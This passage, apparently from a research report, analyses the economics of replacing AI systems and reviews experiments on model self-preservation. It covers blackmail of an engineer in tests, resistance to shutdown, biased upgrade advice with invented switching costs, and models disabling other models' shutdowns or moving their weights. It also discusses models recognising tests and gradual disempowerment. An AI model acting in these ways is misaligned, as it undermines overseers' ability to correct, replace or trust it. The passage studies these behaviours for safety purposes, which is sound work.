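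The same problem affects the decision to replace the system, which depends on g − S. The incumbent may supply both numbers if engineers ask it how long a migration would take and how well a rival performs. Suppose S is $2 million but the system reports $7 million. The firm then replaces it only 30% of the time, just as if the cost had risen. The loss is the $1.25 million in missed improvements, which is less than with a real increase because a firm that switches anyway pays only $2 million to move. Understating the rival's value by $5 million would have the same effect on the decision.

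The incumbent AI system's wrong estimate of a migration may not be deliberate, since engineers also misjudge migrations. Either way, the firm should get its figures from another source, such as a team that has completed a similar move. A trial migration is better still, as long as the incumbent system did not write the tests.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether a system could reveal its goals through what economists call costly signalling. In the standard example, education signals ability to employers because less able people find it harder to obtain. A system loses more by being overruled if its goals differ from people's, so one that readily asks for human decisions may be better aligned. But counting the requests isn't enough, because a system could ask often about cases in which its choice would match people's anyway and decide the others alone.

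### Courts, reputation and rival suppliers

A contract can safely leave gaps if something outside it fills them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a person and a robot that each get a reward for every box they carry across a room. When a vase stands in the way, the person walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because someone who breaks it could have to pay for it, be fired, damage their reputation or feel guilty. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

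Today's language models can usually recognize that people object to broken vases, but recognizing a norm doesn't give a system a reason to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution must let AI systems draw on norms from outside their reward functions. They don't recommend building in a fixed list of values, because the right answer depends on the situation. If a robot is carrying boxes of urgent medical supplies, for example, breaking a vase along the way may be acceptable.

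Courts can reach an AI system only through people or companies. Hadfield and Koh point out that human commerce relies on registered identities, which AI agents lack. A law could make an agent's registered owner liable for everything it does, but courts rarely hold people responsible for acts they could not foresee or prevent. The law could instead let people sue the agent itself, but the agent would then need to hold assets that a court could seize. Reputation depends on reliable records, and some agents may be able to erase or falsify theirs.

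Developers and customers can still face lawsuits, which gives developers a reason to train their systems better. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Redrawing the AI Map* that a customer may remain accountable for an AI system's output whichever supplier produced it. The customer may then try to recover its losses from the supplier. But in Burnat and Davidson's formula, higher switching costs reduce the share of losses the customer can recover, so a system that makes itself hard to replace would also weaken its developer's incentive to train it better.

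The remaining protection is a rival supplier, which helps only if it behaves independently of the incumbent. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for groups of agents that seem to offer several opinions but make the same mistakes. Suppose the insurer has a second model check the first, and each misses 10% of fraudulent claims. If their errors are independent, both miss a claim 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss it in

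0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%

of cases. Models with different names can have correlated errors because they learned from similar data or started from the same base model.

Independent systems may also learn to act in each other's interest. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. Two models might similarly learn to protect each other from replacement, but this is speculative, because the experiments rewarded each algorithm directly for higher profits.

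A more ordinary danger is that the incumbent decides how its rivals are used. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other models and tools. Hydari and Muzaffar point out that it controls which ones get work and which ones it replaces, even if they all connect through an open standard. If the insurer's orchestrator sends a trial model only the hardest claims, the model will look worse than it is, so the insurer should choose the trial claims at random.

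### Employees are strategic too

A strong objection is that employees also have goals of their own and skills that suit one employer, and economists have studied them for decades. The manager in Shleifer and Vishny's model does much of what a strongly strategic AI system might do. The theory can therefore handle a strategic asset, as long as economists treat it as another player in the game. But its usual remedies for problems with employees depend on conditions that may not hold for AI systems.

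| | Employee | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Can be enough to secure cooperation | May have no value to the system |
| Law | Reaches the employee directly | Reaches the developer or customer |
| Copying | Each person works in one place | One model may work in thousands of firms |
| Testing | Staged tests are slow and limited | A firm may be able to reset the system and test it many times |
| Leaving | May take clients and knowledge to a rival | Takes nothing, unless its supplier holds the records |

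Wages work as an incentive because most employees want money for purposes outside the firm. A claims handler who is about to lose her job may still train her successor for a bonus. Shleifer and Vishny note that generous severance pay can reduce a manager's reasons to entrench himself, and that owning shares makes him bear some of the cost if he does. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is the reward its developer sets in training, so the customer has to rely on the developer to set it correctly.

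The law restrains employees in ways that wages don't. An employee who hides files or sabotages a handover can face dismissal and a lawsuit, and future employers may hear about it. An employer can switch off an AI system without notice or severance, but the threat of shutdown deters the system only if avoiding shutdown serves its goal. In a strongly strategic system, that threat may encourage concealment, as the threat of dismissal sometimes does in people.

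An employee can't be copied across firms, so one employee's misconduct usually stays local. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a manager with an independent 1% chance of becoming entrenched. About ten firms will have the problem, and they can hire from the other 990. If all 1,000 firms instead use one model with a 1% chance of behaving this way everywhere, the expected number of affected firms is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 will need alternatives at once.

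Other differences favour the AI system. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, whereas developers can in principle build agents with no reason to shirk. Liu adds that a firm can copy, reset and inspect agents at little social cost. The insurer could put an AI agent through 2,000 staged handovers to see whether it ever hides a file, which it couldn't do with its head of claims.

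A dismissed AI system can also do less harm to the firm than some dismissed managers can. Shleifer and Vishny use their theory to explain why a company's shares can rise when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though firing him would have harmed shareholders. If customers trust him personally, he can take them with him when he is fired, but if he dies, the firm probably keeps many of them and no longer pays his salary. An AI system doesn't leave for a competitor, and if the insurer itself holds the customer records and the system's memory, the replacement system can use both.

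Some remedies for entrenched managers could also work for AI systems. Head offices often give divisions a fixed investment budget even when the company has plenty of money. Shleifer and Vishny explain this partly as a way to stop division managers from entrenching themselves. An insurer could limit how many tools, permissions and records its AI agent may add before a person reviews them. Like a fixed budget, the limit would also block some useful improvements.

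### Whether the switching cost still caps the loss

In ordinary hold-up, a supplier can take no more than the customer's switching cost, because the customer can always leave. The same limit applies to a goal-directed system if the customer can see the harm and is still able to leave, which makes the case for treating such a system differently much weaker.

Visibility is the more likely problem. A supplier profits from a price rise only if the customer pays it, so the rise appears on an invoice. An AI system whose goal conflicts with the insurer's may do best if nobody notices the harm. Ignoring other costs, the insurer's total loss is

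monthly loss × months until discovery + switching cost.

The switching cost limits a customer's losses only after the customer discovers that the AI system is causing them. Suppose an agent costs an insurer $100,000 a month by approving claims it should reject, and switching costs $2 million. If the insurer finds out immediately, it can limit its loss to $2 million by leaving. If it finds out after four years, it has already lost $4.8 million, and leaving brings the total to $6.8 million. If the switching cost has risen to $7 million by then, the total is $11.8 million.

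The insurer can usually still leave by ending its requests to a hosted model or turning off its own machines. A system could prevent this only if it controlled the insurer's accounts or computers, or had copies running elsewhere. A more common obstacle would be having no alternative to switch to. If the insurer left anyway, it would lose the quasi-rent on AI in general, because nobody on its staff could do the work.

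A company can also benefit from keeping an agent that causes some undetected losses. If the claims agent brings in $3 million a year and its unintended goal costs the insurer $1.2 million, the insurer gains $1.8 million a year by keeping the agent, unless it can get a better one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that it can be rational to give a moderately misaligned agent a particular kind of task if the agent is capable enough, but that trusting it with every kind of decision requires near-perfect alignment. It may therefore make sense for the insurer to let the agent read claims but not choose its own successor.

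### Planned retention and side effects

An AI system can become hard to replace without planning to. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) describes how years of personal history with one AI make leaving difficult, because the user would have to start again with a system that has no record of them. That history can include family troubles and ways of coping, so the switching cost is partly psychological. A right to transfer the data to another provider would reduce that cost.

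Hydari and Muzaffar describe a similar build-up in organizations, which they call "rule debt". A business rule, such as when to refer a claim to a manager, moves from a controlled software system into an agent's instructions, where it has no formal owner, version history or tests. A firm that replaces the agent has to find all such rules and reconcile them with its official policy, even though the agent did nothing to hide them.

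People may also lose the ability to notice what is wrong. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts Arthur's model of lock-in by making a technology's appeal depend on the quality of its results divided by the effort they take. Suppose a claims handler gets 95% of decisions right by spending 30 minutes on each, and 85% right by accepting the AI system's draft after five minutes. Careful review yields 3.2 percentage points per minute and accepting the draft yields 17, so accepting the draft looks more than five times as good. As more handlers do this, errors spread and the handlers lose the skill to detect them.

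Selection can also make hard-to-replace systems common, even if no system acts to avoid replacement. Suppose 200 firms review their systems once a year, with gains from better ones drawn as in the replacement model. The switching cost is $2 million in 100 firms and $7 million in the other 100. The chance that a system survives each review is 0.2 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, so after three reviews about one of the first 100 systems and 34 of the second 100 are still in use. Almost all the remaining systems are therefore hard to replace.

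Hadfield and Koh describe a more extreme model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, in which machines produce either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and buyers can't reliably tell them from ordinary machines. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants, so better inspection could prevent it.

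*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. In this theory's terms, people had bargaining power because they were hard to replace. As AI systems do more of the work, governments would depend less on taxes from wages and could more easily ignore their citizens, as some oil states can. People would also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make human work a worse alternative even before AI can fully replace it.

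People could lose control even if no AI system seeks power, because companies and governments that keep people in charge could be outcompeted by those that don't. A country could try to protect its citizens by distributing the profits from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state depended less on them. They conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this loss of control.

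The argument identifies plausible incentives but doesn't estimate how quickly they would take effect or how strongly voters and regulators would resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument is more convincing as an explanation of how people could lose influence without an AI conspiracy than as a forecast that they will.

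A firm needs to know whether its system is planning to avoid replacement, because the remedies differ. Suppose the insurer requires its agent to keep all notes in a standard format, which should reduce the switching cost from $7 million to $4 million. If the high cost was a side effect, the reform should raise the probability of replacement from 30% to 60%. But a system planning to avoid replacement would have a reason to make itself hard to replace in another way, so the cost might rise again.

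A renewed rise in switching costs would not prove that the system had a plan, since ordinary neglect can also raise them. For a fairer test, the insurer could give identical work to two groups of copies of the same agent and tell only one group that their replacement is under review. If that group consistently left worse notes or gave higher estimates of migration costs than the other group, neglect would be an unlikely explanation.

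## How current AI systems behave when facing replacement

In most published experiments, researchers tell a model that someone plans to replace it or shut it down, then record what it does. This is simpler than testing whether an agent would leave worse notes for its successor. Some models have responded with blackmail, sabotage or biased advice. The rates vary widely with the model and the wording of its instructions, and most of the tests used invented settings.

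### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes tests in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company. It was given emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 84% of these tests, according to Notebookcheck's *Anthropic’s Opus 4 model resorts to blackmail*.

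Fortune (2025) reported that the testers had left Opus 4 only two real options, blackmail or accepting replacement. According to the system card, the model generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself. But the card also stated, as Quartz reported, that every version tested could "be made to act inappropriately" for goals related to self-preservation.

A month later, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic's study of 16 models from several developers. They varied whether the agent was threatened with replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Some models did so under the threat of replacement alone, but the models almost never did when there was neither a threat nor a conflict. Instructions forbidding such conduct reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

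The usual objection is that the models were acting out an obvious story. Lynch and colleagues partly answered this by examining Opus 4's written reasoning. The model committed blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 7% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test. This is evidence against pure role-play, but it isn't conclusive, because a model playing a part might also write that the situation is real.

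Blackmail is an unusual switching cost because it falls on the engineer rather than the company. The company could remove most of the leverage by having someone else decide whether to replace the system.

The Jerusalem Post reports that newer Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, have not committed blackmail in this evaluation. Anthropic credits changes in training, especially combining explanations of principles with examples of good conduct, but still considers the problem unsolved. It has also warned that training a model on prompts much like those in the test can lower the score without improving behaviour elsewhere.

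Newer models are also better at recognizing tests. Anthropic withheld the full results from the Haiku 4.5 system card, which Willison quotes, because the model often said it was being tested. A later card, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use even when it did not say so. Zvi thinks this has not distorted the results much yet. The fall from 96% to zero is therefore a real change in the test results, but it is uncertain how much behaviour has changed outside the test.

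### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit, tested whether models resist shutdown when they have no blackmail material. In the test, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), 13 models worked through a series of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

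The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

These models had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether this conflict could explain the behaviour. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only looked around briefly before complying.

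| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
| You may get a shutdown notice and must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. In 500 runs of each of the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, and the researchers did not claim that their wording would work everywhere. But if these models had a strong tendency to preserve themselves, it should have appeared when they were threatened with replacement.

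Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to have found a survival drive and agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish their task. They added that a similar instruction had not stopped resistance in every model they tested. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the task explanation is itself worrying, because almost any task gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown. A DeepMind researcher answered that the results show only reasoning about the task at hand, not a general tendency to stay in use.

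Whether replacement interrupts a task depends on the kind of work. A coding agent can finish its job before the company replaces it, but an insurer's claims agent always has another claim waiting and so is always in the middle of a task. The insurer should therefore tell the agent explicitly that replacement takes priority over the remaining claims.

Thorstad doubts that Palisade's results are much evidence about catastrophes. They come from one study of one harmless task, the models resisted less when the instructions were clearer, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. The harmlessness of the task is a weaker objection here, because replacing an insurer's software is much more ordinary than a catastrophe.

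### Models that judge their own replacement

An AI system facing replacement is more likely to give a company bad advice than to blackmail it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's advice about an upgrade changes when it is the model that would be replaced. They wrote 1,000 scenarios comparing a deployed model with a candidate replacement, and the candidate scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the deployed model and once as the candidate.

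The researchers counted a case as self-preservation bias if a model recommended keeping the old system when in the role of that system, but recommended replacing it when in the role of the new one. A consistent adviser would give the same recommendation in both roles, whatever it thought of the upgrade. The rate of bias was above 40% for 13 of the 23 models and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. Newer models were not always less biased, since GPT-5.1 scored 20% and GPT-5.2 scored 61%.

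Biased models often cited switching costs and operational risks that appeared nowhere in the scenario when they played the deployed system, but called such costs negligible when they played the candidate to replace it. Migliarini and colleagues found most of the bias in cases where the candidate was less than two points better, which made the choice debatable. An insurer that asks its current AI system what a migration would cost may be in a similar position, because nobody knows the true figure.

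Caution about a small improvement is not itself a bias, since the models also tended to keep the old system when they judged two other systems as outsiders and the gap was small. For one OpenAI model, the neutral judgments at small gaps mostly matched those it made in the deployed role, so it may have been exaggerating in the candidate role. Across models, however, Migliarini and colleagues found that the neutral judgments were closer to those made in the candidate role, especially where the bias was strongest.

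The results also depended on wording. The table shows the bias in two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, one of which writes out long reasoning before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 33% |
| We will compare your answer with a competitor's | 81% | 39% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 68% | 17% |
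| This is an evaluation | 79% | 20% |
| Put the company's utility above your own interests | 48% | 27% |
| You should accept replacement | 32% | 3% |

More reasoning also reduced the bias in other models. But the reasoning version of Qwen became less biased when the researchers told it that it was being evaluated, so part of its better score may come from recognizing the test.

A serious objection to this experiment is that the models may have been role-playing, since the researchers assigned each one a side and a person assigned a side might also argue for it. Migliarini and colleagues accept that they measured choices rather than motives. They partly addressed the objection by using real benchmark results and giving some models their own names. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude's results were also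 better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A company that relied on this advice would find it much easier to upgrade to its supplier's newer model than to change suppliers.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault of agreeing to be replaced by almost any challenger, including some with lower scores. Its low rate of bias therefore does not make it a good adviser, since an insurer that followed its advice might pay for a migration and get a worse system.

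### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests in which one model's work would lead to the shutdown of another. The first model might have to grade the second model's performance or manage the server that held the second model's weights. The researchers never asked the first model to protect the second, but documents described how the two had worked together. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other model.

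*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports how often some models acted to protect another model. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had a good history with in 99.7% of trials. Gemini 3 Pro moved another model's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly to do work that would lead to a shutdown, and sometimes tried to change the user's mind.

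Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when it had information about another model, and in 1% when it did not.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know why this happens. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, and safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause anything that looks like harm. An independent replication gives some support to the last explanation. It confirmed the general pattern in five of the models, though some rates differed considerably. It also found that models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected another AI, which is hard to explain as loyalty among AI systems.

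This makes a rival's model a less reliable check on biased self-assessment. If the insurer asks a rival's model to grade its claims agent, the grade may be too generous when the model is told that a low grade would lead to the agent's removal. The insurer can reduce this risk by not telling the model what the grade is for.

### How far the results apply to real work

Few experiments have used realistic workplaces. *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) gave Gemini models coding tasks in Google's own research software, with opportunities to pursue their own goals. The models did not scheme without special prompting, but they sometimes did when the prompt encouraged them to act independently or gave them a hidden goal.

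Kahn reports a similar result from Google DeepMind in March 2026. The earlier blackmail and sabotage came largely from prompts that stressed the goal's importance, and almost vanished without them. The researchers noted that companies hardly ever write such prompts. Song says her team's prompts contained no such language. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved another model's weights when it ran in the software that companies use to build agents, though the scenario was still invented.

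Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the behaviour. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. They added that their selection of studies probably favoured striking findings, and that responsible researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviour realistically.

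Some current models can act as the goal-directed case in the previous section requires, but clear instructions often stop them. No experiment shows a model keeping a goal of staying in use from one job to the next.

### Favouritism without a plan

A simple bias in a model's judgment can also make replacement look worse than it is. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues showed that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing. The models could often recognize their own writing, and they favoured it more as they became better at recognizing it.

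Suppose the insurer's present model compares its own letters with a rival's, and the rival's are really better 60% of the time. If the judge picks its own letter in one comparison out of five regardless of quality, and is otherwise always right, the rival wins only

0.8 × 60% = 48%

of the comparisons. The insurer would keep the worse model. It can avoid this by having people judge a sample of the letters, or by using a judge unrelated to either model.

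Models may also favour AI-written text in general. In 2025, Walter Laurito and colleagues gave language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by AI. The models chose the AI version more often than human judges did. An AI judge with this bias would underrate human work, so a company relying on it could overestimate the cost of doing without AI.

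Neither study shows that a model was trying to avoid replacement. A model may score wording higher because it is familiar, and sometimes the model's own answer really is better.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Users can make a model hard to retire, as happened with GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Many users complained, some because they had lost a working tool and others because they missed the model's warmth or thought of it as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

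In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Thousands of people signed petitions to keep it, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The attachment of a small minority had helped keep the model available for about six months.

Some of users' attachment to GPT-4o probably came from its training. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had put too much weight on users' immediate reactions. Training on those reactions favours answers that people like, which leads them to miss the model when it is replaced. This can raise the switching cost, though neither OpenAI nor the model intended it.

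*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resisting shutdown to include a model asking its users to object or playing on their guilt. The protests over GPT-4o's replacement are not evidence of such resistance, because users had their own reasons to complain.

### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments measured whether a model had raised the real cost of replacing it. Blackmail threatens a person, and inventing a switching cost changes only the estimate of what replacement would cost. None of these studies, system cards or news reports documents a deployed system that deliberately made itself costlier to replace. Lynch and colleagues also said in 2025 they had seen no evidence of blackmail or similar conduct by models in real use.

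In the best-known incident of 2026, which was of a different kind, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July during a security evaluation and helped one another without permission. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because companies rarely investigate why a migration was expensive. Uuk and colleagues argue more broadly that people may be unable to detect the most serious incidents or trace their cause.

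Some researchers have deliberately trained models to resist replacement. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that argues against being replaced by citing accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. An AI judge scores the model's conversations from 1 to 10 across 36 scenarios. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a model's hidden habit of citing transition risks and sunk costs. Such tests measure what a model says, so they would miss one that politely accepts its replacement but leaves files that nobody else can use.

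A direct test would measure how much work a successor needs to take over. Copies of an agent would run the same project for several weeks, long enough to build tools and records. The researchers would use the informed and uninformed groups from the insurer's test in the previous section and add a third group, whose agents are told that new human staff will take over but the agent will stay. This third group is needed because expecting any reader might change how an agent writes its notes. An outside team would then measure how much work each takeover actually required and compare it with the agent's own estimate.

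A helpful agent should leave better notes when it knows a successor will need them. If successors instead had more difficulty taking over from agents that expected replacement, this would be hard to explain innocently, particularly if the difference disappeared when the agent's goal no longer depended on staying in use. The researchers should also include a model trained to resist replacement in this way, to check that the test can detect it.

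Such a test would be expensive with human engineers. Suppose a takeover usually takes 40 hours, with a standard deviation of 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 220 projects in each of two groups, or about 17,600 hours of engineers' time in total. They could run the test more cheaply by giving each project to the same new model and counting how many of the project's tests it passes on the first day.
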